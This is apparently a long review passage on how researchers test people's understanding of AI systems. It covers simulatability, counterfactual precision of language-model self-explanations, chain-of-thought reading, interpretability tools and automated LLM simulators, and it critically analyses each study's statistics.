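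A manager who cannot tell needs better explanations or training. If she isn't looking, the company could instead reduce her workload or hide the network's score until she has entered her own. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest trying something similar. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which people's final decisions were most accurate when they had to make a provisional decision before seeing the AI's answer.

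Researchers also disagree about whether people need to predict a system to use it well. Baer and colleagues accept that prediction may not translate into better joint performance, but call it a minimal requirement because explanations that cannot help people predict an AI in a controlled setting are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) think the ability is probably neither necessary nor sufficient, because people rarely have to predict a model's output at work.

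People do not always seem to need to predict a network's scores to make good decisions with them. A warning that the network was trained on few applicants with foreign degrees could help a manager notice wrong scores even if she cannot predict whether they will be too high or too low. A failed prediction test is stronger evidence against an explanation meant to show how the network weighs its inputs than against a warning like this.

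### Professionals doing their own work

Some researchers have tested explanations on professionals doing tasks from their own jobs. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) recruited eight people who scored sleep recordings professionally and had at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics. They marked arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that doctors count when diagnosing disorders such as sleep apnoea. A neural network suggested where arousals began.

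In two sessions, the scorers had the network's suggestions from the start. In two others, they scored a recording alone and then revised their work using the suggestions. In one session of each kind, they saw only the suggestions. In the other, they also saw the network's confidence and which signals had influenced each suggestion.

The researchers measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of marked events that are real) and recall (the share of real events that someone marked):

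F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

To calculate it, Kraft and colleagues needed to know which arousals were real, but the experts hardly agreed, with an average kappa of about 0.12 between pairs of scorers. The team therefore used two answer keys. One came from the clinical records used to train the network, and the other combined those records with the eight participants' unaided work.

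| Answer key | Scorers alone | Scorers revising with the network | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical records used in training | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Experts' consensus | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The network's help made a significant difference when the scorers were measured against the records. It made none when they were measured against the consensus, because they found more of the real arousals but also marked more false ones. The network seems to have moved them towards the habits of the people who labelled its training data, which is an improvement only if those people were right.

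Kraft and colleagues also report that explanations improved performance by about 30% when scorers revised their own work. This figure comes from dividing the scorers' F1 by the network's F1 on the same recording, with the clinical records as the answer key.

| Network's help | Explanations | Network alone | Scorers with network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | No | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
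| From the start | Yes | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| After scoring alone | No | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| After scoring alone | Yes | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

Each row is a different patient's recording, and all eight scorers worked on the same recording in each condition. The network happened to do worse on both recordings that came with explanations, which raises the ratio even if the explanations did nothing. In absolute terms, the scorers did better with explanations when revising (0.59 versus 0.52) and worse when they had help from the start (0.54 versus 0.58). The researchers used the ratio to allow for differences between recordings, but it can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the patient. They could have separated the two by giving each recording to half of the scorers with explanations and to the other half without them.

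Sessions also took longer with explanations. When scorers revised their work, the median session lasted 66 minutes with explanations and 38 without. When they had help from the start, it lasted 36 minutes with explanations and 18 without. All eight scorers said the explanations were completely understandable, and on average they trusted the network more with explanations (8.8 out of 10) than without (7.3). Kraft and colleagues did not test whether the scorers could predict what the network would mark, so the study cannot show whether understanding the network made anyone a better scorer.

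Studies of fraud detection show that results depend heavily on the choice of criterion. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), three professional analysts reviewed online purchases that were hard for a model to classify. The researchers adjusted the data so that half of the purchases were fraudulent, and they measured accuracy. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, the researchers credited the explanations with a significant improvement.

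Amarasinghe and colleagues tested the same analysts again on different purchases, of which 15% were fraudulent, as in real life. Analysts could also pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they would at work. The researchers measured how much revenue the shop lost compared with perfect decisions, rather than accuracy. Blocking an honest customer's $2,000 order costs the shop far more than blocking a $20 order, but both mistakes lower accuracy by the same amount. Under these conditions, they found no evidence that adding explanations helped analysts more than showing the model's score alone.

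In the larger study in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The study compared eight versions of an attribution method based on Shapley values, which divide an output among the inputs according to how much each adds, on average, to different combinations of the others. None reliably improved decision accuracy compared with giving no explanation, but the estimates were imprecise, so moderate benefits or harms remain possible. With three of the versions, the odds that participants would report higher confidence rose by about 50% to 60%.

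### Can decision quality replace the test?

If the company wants better shortlists, it might seem simpler to measure only the shortlists and not understanding. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) make the general case for this approach, proposing to value an explanation by how much it improves expected performance on a specified decision.

Guo and colleagues distinguish three quantities. If half of all applicants would do well in the job, a manager who knew nothing about individuals would make the right decision 50% of the time. Someone who made perfect use of the application forms might be right 80% of the time. The theoretical value of explanation is the difference, 30 points, which is the most that anyone could gain from the information. If managers who see the form and the network's score are already right 70% of the time, an explanation could add about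 10 more points. This is the human-complementary value. The behavioural value is what managers actually gain when they receive the explanation, perhaps 4 points.

This helps the company interpret a disappointing result. If managers could have gained 10 points but gained none, the explanation failed. If they were already close to 80%, even an excellent explanation could not have helped much.

Better decisions are also a reasonable goal for explanations, but Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

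But people can make good decisions without understanding the AI, most easily by copying it. In the experiment with meals, someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time, while people who saw explanations were right 74% of the time. In the experiments with apartments, someone who copied the model would have done better than the average participant on ordinary apartments.

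One of the professional sleep scorers did nearly the same. In the session that showed the network's suggestions from the start, without explanations, this scorer looked only at the places the network had marked, accepted almost all of them and finished in five minutes. This scorer's arousal count was closer to the clinical record than any other participant's. In other sessions, the scorer counted far too many arousals, including many false ones suggested by the network.

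People can also decide well because they know their own field. Guo and colleagues prove an extreme version of this, in which an ideal decision-maker knows exactly how the inputs relate to the right answer. She would gain nothing from an explanation, because a computer generates the explanation from the input and the output and adds no information about the case beyond what they contain. If she could see all of the model's inputs, she would not need its output either. A recruiter like this could therefore draw up perfect shortlists while knowing nothing about the network.

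Real managers are not ideal, so explanations might help them. But even if their decisions do improve, the cause could be something other than understanding. A chart might lead them to slow down and read the form again, or to follow a network that is usually right. To find out, the company would have to test the managers' understanding separately and check whether those whose understanding improved most also improved their decisions most.

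Decision quality also can't be used to test everyone who needs to understand the network. The auditor, who has to find out whether it penalises parental leave, may never shortlist anyone. A rejected applicant who wants to contest her score doesn't make the company's decision.

For managers, the difference matters most when the network gets worse. Suppose the network is right about 90% of applicants this year, and one manager copies it while another can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Their shortlists may be equally good. If a new kind of applicant then reduces the network's accuracy to 60%, the first manager's decisions will also get worse, and the company could not have predicted this from this year's shortlists. The company could detect the difference beforehand by giving both managers some deliberately wrong scores, provided that they cannot spot those scores through recruiting skill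 alone.

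## Testing how well people understand language models

Suppose the hiring company replaces its network with a language model that reads each application and writes a one-paragraph recommendation with reasons. A manager could predict whether the old network would give someone at least 70 points, but she can't predict a paragraph word for word. Two paragraphs with almost no words in common may also contain the same recommendation.

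The explanations also differ. LIME produces a chart, but a language model gives its explanations in ordinary sentences, as people the manager has known all her life do. If a colleague rejects an applicant for lacking a driving licence that the job requires, she can be fairly sure he will reject the next applicant without one. She will probably expect the same of the model, and researchers have tested whether she should.

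### Whether a model's answers match its explanation

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) adapted counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models write about their own answers. They mainly used yes/no questions, which have few possible outputs. When asked "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?", OpenAI's GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that people in Morocco seldom eat pork for religious reasons and that a BLT contains bacon. This explanation was sensible but misleading about GPT-4. Readers would expect the model to answer yes again when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered no.

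The procedure has four steps.

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes several related questions, the counterfactuals.
3. People read the original question, the answer and the explanation, and decide which answer follows for each counterfactual. They set aside any for which no answer follows.
4. The researchers put the remaining counterfactuals to the model and compare its answers with what people inferred.

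This gives two measures:

precision = counterfactuals on which the model gives the inferred answer ÷ counterfactuals for which people could infer an answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those counterfactuals

Suppose the company asks its model whether an applicant who has never managed anyone would suit a job as a team leader. The model answers no, because a team leader needs at least a year's experience managing people. The counterfactuals are questions about four other applicants.

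| Applicant | Answer people infer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant who has never managed anyone | No | No |
| Engineer who has never managed anyone | No | No |
| Nurse who managed a ward for six months | No | Yes |
| Teacher who ran a department for five years | None | Not counted |

The model's explanation doesn't imply an answer for the teacher, because it makes a year's experience necessary but not sufficient. Precision is therefore 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. If a computer rates the accountant and engineer questions 0.8 similar, and each of them 0.5 similar to the nurse question, the average similarity is 0.6 and generality is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. Researchers need both measures because an explanation that applies only to near copies of the original question can have perfect precision and still be of little use. In the experiments, precision and generality were practically unrelated.

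People often disagree about what follows from an explanation. In one example, a model explained its answer about whether a monkey would outlive a human by comparing their average lifespans. Some annotators thought they could infer from this how the model would answer the same question about turtles and sharks. Others disagreed because the explanation didn't include those animals' lifespans. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to infer only what followed logically and to use general knowledge only to fill gaps in the explanation. Annotators still agreed only moderately on the yes/no questions, with a kappa of about 0.5.

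GPT-4's precision on these questions was 81.1% when it wrote its reasoning before answering and 83.9% when it justified its answer afterwards. The older GPT-3.5 scored about 77% either way. As a check, the researchers made models justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure detects bad explanations. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found an explanation. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not improve precision.

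A precision of about 80% is hard to interpret, though, because nobody predicted the answers without an explanation. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If they did about as well on the counterfactuals, someone who ignored the explanations and gave the right answers would have matched the models' answers almost as often. Hase and Bansal designed their baseline and balancing to deal with this problem. The annotators had also passed an entrance test and followed rules about how to reason, so precision measures what a careful reader could infer, which may differ from what a manager in a hurry would infer.

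### When the output is a whole text

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the measure to news summaries and medical advice. It starts from the premise that an explanation can narrow down the possible outputs without identifying a single one. If a model's explanation is that a summary should include the key event, a reader can expect its summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics to mention the ceremony, but can't predict the exact wording.

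A language model first breaks the explanation into separate points. A new input counts only if every point applies to it. Then:

precision = points that appear in the new output ÷ points in the explanation

For example, the company's model might explain that its paragraphs cover an applicant's latest job, longest employment gap and professional certificates. If a new applicant has all three but the model's paragraph about her omits the gap, precision is 2 ÷ 3. For medical advice, the researchers also had to sort the points into the patient's symptoms, which they looked for in the new question, and the recommendations, which they looked for in the new answer.

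| GPT-4 Turbo's task | Explanation written | Precision | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before the output | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| News summaries | After the output | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Medical advice | Before the output | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Medical advice | After the output | 0.59 | 0.26 |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that medical advice is harder to predict because a small change in the question can change the answer completely. For example, a model's advice to someone with chest pain during exercise might be to warm up properly, but if the person mentions taking a caffeine supplement, the advice might be to stop taking it.

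The good result for summaries is less impressive than it looks. Almost any competent summary mentions the key event, so readers would have expected that without an explanation. The researchers had also instructed the model to keep its explanations of summaries abstract, so they apply widely and are easy for the model to satisfy. Participants also made no predictions. Instead, six students checked whether each point appeared in the input and the output, which tests whether the model did what it had described, but not whether a reader could have anticipated it.

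The poor medical result is also uncertain. The automatic breakdown into points was correct for only 57% of the medical explanations, compared with 96% of the summaries. When the researchers gave the model its original explanation to follow, precision rose to 1.00. They take this as evidence that the low scores come from the model's behaviour rather than the method. The result does make faulty breakdowns a less likely cause, but a model that follows an explanation closely may repeat even the points that the breakdown put in the wrong group.

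Chen and colleagues proposed another test for open-ended output, one that people can pass or fail. A participant reads the explanation and a new input, then picks the model's real output from a set that also contains fakes. The company could show a manager four paragraphs about a new applicant, only one of them written by the model. The fakes should be just as well written but conflict with the explanation, for example by leaving out the employment gap. A manager who guessed would be right 25% of the time, and the scores of managers who do the task without the explanation would provide the missing baseline.

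### Predictions with and without the model's explanation

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's yes/no answers to follow-up questions. The volunteers were university students, most of whom used language models often. As a baseline, they first made predictions knowing only the original question and GPT-4's answer to it. They then made predictions with GPT-4's explanation as well. They had to guess every time, rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and write down how they had decided. The instructions stressed that they should predict the model's answer, even if they thought it was wrong.

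With the explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. (The results for the separate question types average 63.6%, so one of the published figures is slightly off.) If people answered each of the 700 follow-up questions once per phase, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is roughly five percentage points, so the explanations may not have improved predictions at all. Everyone saw the explanations in the second phase, so practice could also have contributed to both increases.

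The rise in confidence is the more worrying result, because people who feel surer of a model without predicting it any better may stop checking it. But the study can't show whether they became overconfident, because the researchers did not measure the calibration gap.

The study's main purpose was to test whether the result depends on how researchers make the follow-up questions, so it compared seven methods.

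| How the follow-up question was made | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote it | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote it | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote it | 58% | 58% |
| Changing a condition, such as the sea level | 36% | 40% |
| Replacing a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changing a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Adding relevant facts | 76% | 82% |

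A researcher who used only GPT-3.5's questions might have concluded that explanations slightly reduce accuracy, while one who used only questions made by adding facts might have concluded that they improve it. With 100 questions of each type, these differences could all be chance. Accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% to 82% depending on the type of question, a difference much too large to be chance, so the type of question mattered far more than the explanation.

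Participants could predict GPT-4's answers to the easy types of follow-up without understanding much about it. When a follow-up was almost a paraphrase of the original question, many assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer again, and they were usually right. When the follow-up changed a condition, they did worse than chance, so they must have shared some wrong expectation. The instructions may have contributed to it, because they listed "a reversed condition should lead to the opposite answer" as a typical reason for a prediction, and GPT-4 may often have kept its original answer.

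Participants' notes suggest that explanations helped when they contained a criterion that people could apply to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned a national programme of free or cheaper school lunches, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations did not help when they omitted the condition that had changed. Some misled people with a persuasive detail that turned out not to matter. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

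### Reading a chain of thought

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences led to which in the longer chains of thought that newer models write. Readers would need to be able to do this to treat a chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer.

To find out, they deleted one sentence from a chain of thought, kept the others up to a later target sentence, and had the model write the target again. If the new sentence meant something different, they concluded the target depended on the deleted one. The model always chose the most probable next word, so only the deletion could change what it wrote. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were on a scale up to 10. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change,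 and ignored the cases in between. They checked 200 of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

The chains of thought came from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had correctly solved 15 school maths problems. Each of the 50 test questions showed a problem and the chain of thought up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Participants had to find the only one of the four that the target depended on. As a hint, they saw how the target would have begun without that sentence. The 80 participants were native English speakers with university degrees, and the researchers paid bonuses for high scores.

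On average, participants chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with more education or more experience of AI did no better, and neither did people who spent longer on a question. People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts but only 20.9% on Qwen's. The below-chance score on Qwen's texts suggests that people were following mistaken expectations rather than just guessing.

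On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. Levy and colleagues report in their abstract that 42% of these popular choices were right, but in the body of the paper they give 40%. Only 40% is possible, because 10 of 25 is 40% and 11 of 25 is 44%. Blind guessing would get 10 or more of the 25 right about 7% of the time. They also report that the most popular choice was right on 40% of all 50 questions, which is 20 questions. Blind guessing would get 20 or more right only about 1.4% of the time, so participants as a group did know something.

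However, deleting a sentence may change the wording or order of what the model writes without changing its reasoning. Some of the researchers' published questions support this objection. In one, Carla is downloading a file when her computer restarts, and she has to begin again. The target sentence is a question about whether she loses her progress. The right answer was an earlier sentence saying that the model would break the problem into parts. Without that sentence, the model wrote "Let me break it down step by step" where the target had been, so the deletion had only moved this statement later.

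Most participants who agreed on an answer to that question chose the sentence about the restart, which is what the target is about. Deleting that sentence made no difference, probably because the problem itself still contained the same fact. The method therefore counts a fact as unimportant whenever it is available to the model in two places, and marks people wrong for choosing it.

In another question, deleting "Let me calculate 25% of 16" changed the target from "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" to a sentence beginning "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25". These are two ways of doing the same calculation. In a third question, the right answer was "Okay, let's see", the first sentence of the text. Without it, the model no longer wrote "Wait, is that right?" 17 sentences later. The two continuations may have been almost equally probable, in which case a tiny change could have determined which one the model wrote.

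Other questions fit the researchers' interpretation better. When they deleted the sentence in which a model worked out that 16 students remained, the model first checked who was left and then calculated 25% of them. Most participants correctly chose that sentence.

The objection therefore applies to some of the questions, though it is unclear how many. The experiment still shows that people are poor at telling which sentences influenced the next ones, but not that they are wrong about what the model's final answer depends on. To test that, researchers could delete a sentence, let the model finish, and see whether its answer changes. They could also replace the sentence with a paraphrase. If the target still changes, it depends on the wording. Finally, they could have the model write each target many times with some randomness, to find cases where two continuations were almost equally likely.

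The hiring company could use this improved version. It would delete the sentence about the employment gap from the model's chain of thought, check whether the recommendation changed, and ask managers to predict the result.

### Guessing what else a model can do

Managers also have to decide which tasks to give a language model. One who has seen it summarise three applications well may let it draft rejection letters or check qualifications. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise in this way. They call the rule that people follow the human generalisation function. It describes how likely a person thinks a model is to answer one question correctly after seeing how it answered another. The quantity they measure is:

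change in belief = estimated chance of a right answer after seeing the other answer − estimated chance before

This approach also works for open-ended output, because people only have to predict whether an answer will be right, however long it is.

If people generalise badly about what models can do, a more capable model can give worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user asks the first model 30 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. After seeing the second model solve a hard problem, he assumes it can do all mathematics and asks it ten questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. The second model gets only 20 of the 30 right.

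To study how people generalise, the researchers used questions from 79 tasks in two standard collections of tests for language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't revise it. For example, someone who learns that a model can do university physics might expect it to manage simple sums, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and used it to choose most of the later pairs. They collected 18,972 responses.

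People changed their minds in patterns regular enough for a program to predict from the text of the questions. The researchers then used these predictions to work out which questions people would give to various models. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose for them, because a few good answers made people too confident.

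This result depends on simulated choices, because the researchers did not observe anyone using a model for real work. Participants also judged an unnamed model, whereas a real user may have months of experience with a particular one. Current models answer most of these test questions correctly, so the effect's size has probably changed. People could still make the same mistake when a model does well on tasks that seem hard but fails on some that seem easy.

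The company could turn the method into a test for its managers. Each manager would see five of the model's paragraphs and whether experienced recruiters had found each one accurate. She would then estimate how likely the model is to be accurate about each of 20 applicants of other kinds, such as career changers or people with foreign degrees. If her estimates average 80% for applicants the model gets right half the time, she would rely on it too much. The test should also include kinds of applicant that the model handles better than people expect, so that a manager can't do well just by distrusting it.

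### Understanding a model's internal workings

The tests so far concern what a language model writes. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a model, and in 2026 two groups tested whether people without research training can learn from its methods.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents ELIA, a web application that displays three kinds of analysis of a language model, including a heatmap of influential words and a diagram of how information passes through the model's layers. A second language model describes each display in plain language. Eighteen computer science undergraduates used ELIA and answered three multiple-choice questions about each kind of analysis.

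Novices got 95% of the questions right, people with some experience of language models 98%, and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that ELIA made the analyses easier to understand for people with little experience. But with only 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage for experienced users. The test was so easy that experts had almost no room to do better than novices (a ceiling effect).

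The high scores may not be due to ELIA either. The paper reports no test beforehand and no comparison group, so the students might have scored as well without the plain-language descriptions. They often relied on the researcher in the room for context, and many found the heatmap confusing. In a harder test, students would have to explain what an unfamiliar display shows about the model, without a description to help them.

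*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that lets people experiment on a language model themselves. The tool uses two techniques. The logit lens translates the model's internal state at each layer into the words it comes closest to. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. For example, a model completes a sentence about the location of the Colosseum with "Rome". If a user copies in a certain state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the model completes the Colosseum sentence with "Paris" instead, which shows that the copied state was enough to change the answer.

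Sixty-one people with no formal background in AI used either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an existing interactive guide to how language models are built. They then answered 13 multiple-choice questions. PatchLens users got 7.44 right on average and Transformer Explainer users got 8.66. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer right answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so the result is inconclusive. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in AI at the start.

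PatchLens users nevertheless rated their own ability to explain the material slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30. Self-ratings would therefore have ranked the tools in the opposite order, though this difference could also be due to chance. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher (correlations of 0.44 and 0.52), so the ratings were somewhat informative.

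Lincroft and colleagues found a fault in their own test. One question was about how examples in a prompt affect a model, and all four possible answers referred to the model's "weights", another word for its parameters. Transformer Explainer teaches that word but PatchLens does not, so a PatchLens user could have understood the idea and still been unable to choose an answer. That question accounted for about a quarter of the difference between the groups.

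To be fair to both groups, the researchers tested only topics that either tool could teach. The test therefore left out skills specific to PatchLens, such as interpreting the results of a patching experiment. How people used the tools may give some information about what the test missed. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. This is partly because PatchLens shows nothing until someone enters a prompt, and its tutorial encourages people to write their own.

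Some of these prompts were sensible experiments. One participant typed "Earlier I told you my favorite kind of pet" and let the model continue, to see whether it had any information that was not in the prompt. The participant had adapted a tutorial example about a favourite colour, but applying it to a new case takes some understanding. Researchers could score this ability by giving people a claim about a model and asking them to design a prompt to test it, predict the result and say what each possible result would mean.

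## Using AI models in place of human participants

Baer and colleagues estimate that a study needs about 50 people per group to detect a difference of 8.6 points. The hiring company would therefore need about 550 managers to compare ten explanation methods with a control group. Few companies have that many, so some researchers give simulatability tests to language models instead. A language model used in place of a participant is called an LLM simulator, and the procedure is called automated simulatability.

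Replacing human participants with AI models saves a lot of time and money. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 versions of a test for about $7. At ten minutes per version, one person would have needed about 4,100 hours. Other researchers can also repeat an automated test exactly, as long as the same simulator is still available. And because a simulator keeps no memory between separate requests, it can take the same test with and without explanations without practice or tiredness affecting the results.

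Thousands of answers from one simulator show precisely how that simulator behaves, but they don't show how much people differ from one another or whether people would have answered the same way.

### How an automated test runs

ConSim tests explanations of text classifiers, such as one that reads a short biography and guesses the person's occupation. The explanations describe the classifier in terms of concepts, which are recurring patterns in its internal numbers. An algorithm finds these patterns and labels each one, for example with the words that trigger it most strongly. One pattern might respond to "dentistry" and "teeth" and count towards the output "dentist".

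The simulator receives a prompt with up to three parts.

1. A description of the task and the names of the classes. Some versions add a list of the concepts that matter most for each class.
2. Twenty biographies with the classifier's output for each. Some versions add the concepts that contributed to each output.
3. Twenty new biographies with no outputs or explanations. The simulator predicts the classifier's output for each.

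The score is the share of outputs that the simulator predicts correctly. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, the gain is this score minus the score without explanations. Here, both scores come from the same simulator, and the prompts differ only in whether they include explanations. Also as in those tests, the classifier classifies half of the biographies correctly and the other half incorrectly.

A simulator can ignore all this information and infer from the biography alone that the person is a surgeon. To make this harder, Poché and colleagues also ran versions with hidden class names, in which "Surgeon" became "Class_0" and the simulator had to work out what Class_0 meant from the examples and explanations. With GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, explanations clearly improved the score when the names were hidden, but not detectably when the real names were shown.

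Poché and colleagues ranked the methods by counting how often each beat the others under identical conditions. Non-negative matrix factorisation came first with all three language models they used as simulators. This is evidence that the ranking is reliable, but not that it is valid for people, because three models trained on similar text could easily share the same tendencies.

### A high score without any explanation

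*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), by a partly overlapping team, later repeated the experiment with four other simulators and added two more kinds of explanation, feature attributions and written justifications. It broadly reproduced the original ranking but questioned what the scores meant. Simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets when the prompt contained only the task description and the class names, with no explanations or classifier outputs.

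Balancing should have prevented this, since someone who always gives the true answer scores only 0.5 on a balanced test. A score of 0.7 requires more. Suppose there are 100 items, 50 that the classifier got right and 50 that it got wrong. A simulator with a score of 0.7 matches the classifier on 70 of them. At most 50 of those matches can come from the first half, so at least 20 must come from the second, and 20 of 50 is 40%. In general:

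minimum share of errors matched = 2 × score − 1

If the simulator matches only 45 of the classifier's 50 right outputs, it must match 25 of the wrong ones, or 50%.

So the simulators made many of the same mistakes as a classifier they knew nothing about. Some texts probably mislead almost any reader. A biography of a physician who spends most of her time in an operating theatre may lead both the classifier and the simulator to answer "surgeon". Some of the dataset's labels may also be wrong. Balancing protects a test against participants who answer the underlying question correctly, but not against those who make the same mistakes as the classifier.

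On one set of film reviews, simulators that saw no explanations judged the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output, which is the behavior balancing is designed for. Their answers matched the true label more than 90% of the time and the classifier's output only about half the time.

The high baseline matters more because explanations did not raise it substantially. For three of the four simulators, concept explanations typically added only one to three points. Feature attributions helped one simulator significantly, and written justifications helped none. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with most kinds of explanation. Simulators generally scored lower when explicitly told to reproduce the classifier's output even where they disagreed with it.

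Poché and colleagues suspect that simulators mostly solve the task themselves and make little use of the explanations. As evidence, they compare two explanations of a classifier that sorts people into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One associated dentists with "Dentistry" and "teeth". The other only listed words, such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", that counted against "dentist". Both led to an average score of 0.712, although the first looks much more informative.

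However, the first explanation may not have given the simulator any useful information either. Any language model can already predict that dentists' biographies mention teeth, and this doesn't help it predict when the classifier will be wrong. The equal scores could therefore mean either that simulators don't use explanations or that these explanations contained nothing new. Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by training a classifier to follow an odd rule, such as labelling anyone whose biography mentions a university as a physician, and giving the simulator an explanation that describes the rule. If the simulator still predicted the usual occupations, it would not be using the explanation.

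The replication used fairly small simulators, with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones may make better use of their input.

### How hidden names leak

Hiding the class names creates a different problem, called label leakage. Suppose the company's test replaces "interview" and "no interview" with "Class_0" and "Class_1", and an explanation associates Class_1 with the concept "no interview". The simulator learns what Class_1 means but nothing about how the network scores applicants. It can then judge the applicants itself and answer with the right labels.

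To find out how much leakage matters, Poché and colleagues built an explanation method that does nothing but leak, because its only concepts are the class names. When the simulator could see the real class names, this method was no better than no explanation, with a difference of 0.002. When the names were hidden, it beat every real method, with an average score 0.138 higher than prompts without explanations and 0.022 higher than the best real method.

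By subtraction, the best real method gained about 0.116 when class names were hidden and at most about 0.02 when they were visible. Much of the larger gain may therefore be leakage too, since words like "dentistry" and "teeth" identify a hidden class almost as clearly as its name. Removing class names from the explanations would not help, because synonyms would still reveal the classes.

Poché and colleagues recommend including a deliberately leaky method in every test with hidden names. A real method that does no better has not been shown to convey anything about the classifier beyond what the classes are. They also recommend using more items the classifier got wrong, trying several simulators and reporting each separately, and choosing tasks that a language model can't already solve. Arbitrary categories, like the coloured shapes Schuff and colleagues used with people, would meet the last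 condition.

### Whether self-explanations help simulators

Researchers also use simulators to test the explanations that language models give of their own answers, and two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model's explanations help predict its other answers. Eighteen models made and explained yes/no judgements about short descriptions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to resign, though one of the seven datasets consisted of moral dilemmas. Five AI simulators then predicted each model's answer about a similar case, usually a real record that differed in one or two facts. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, seeing the explanations made the simulators' predictions more accurate for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 points.

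Because a high baseline leaves little room for improvement, the paper also reports a normalised gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For the model Gemma 3 4B, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%. That is 10.8 of a possible 29.6 points, or 36.5%.

Some of this gain may have little to do with how a particular model reasons. Without explanations, simulators predicted too often that the answer would change, and did so wrongly in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model gave the same answer again. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. An explanation could have this effect merely by making the first answer sound firm.

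The researchers also replaced each explanation with one by a different family's model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, so about nine-tenths of the benefit remained. This drop was consistent across all five families, and it is the study's best evidence that a model's explanations contain information specific to that model.

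Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviour that is harder to explain. They collected responses to real users' prompts and had an AI agent pick out unexpected behaviour and edit the prompts to find the cause. In 26 of 30 responses to one prompt, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of numbers a piece of code would produce. After the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

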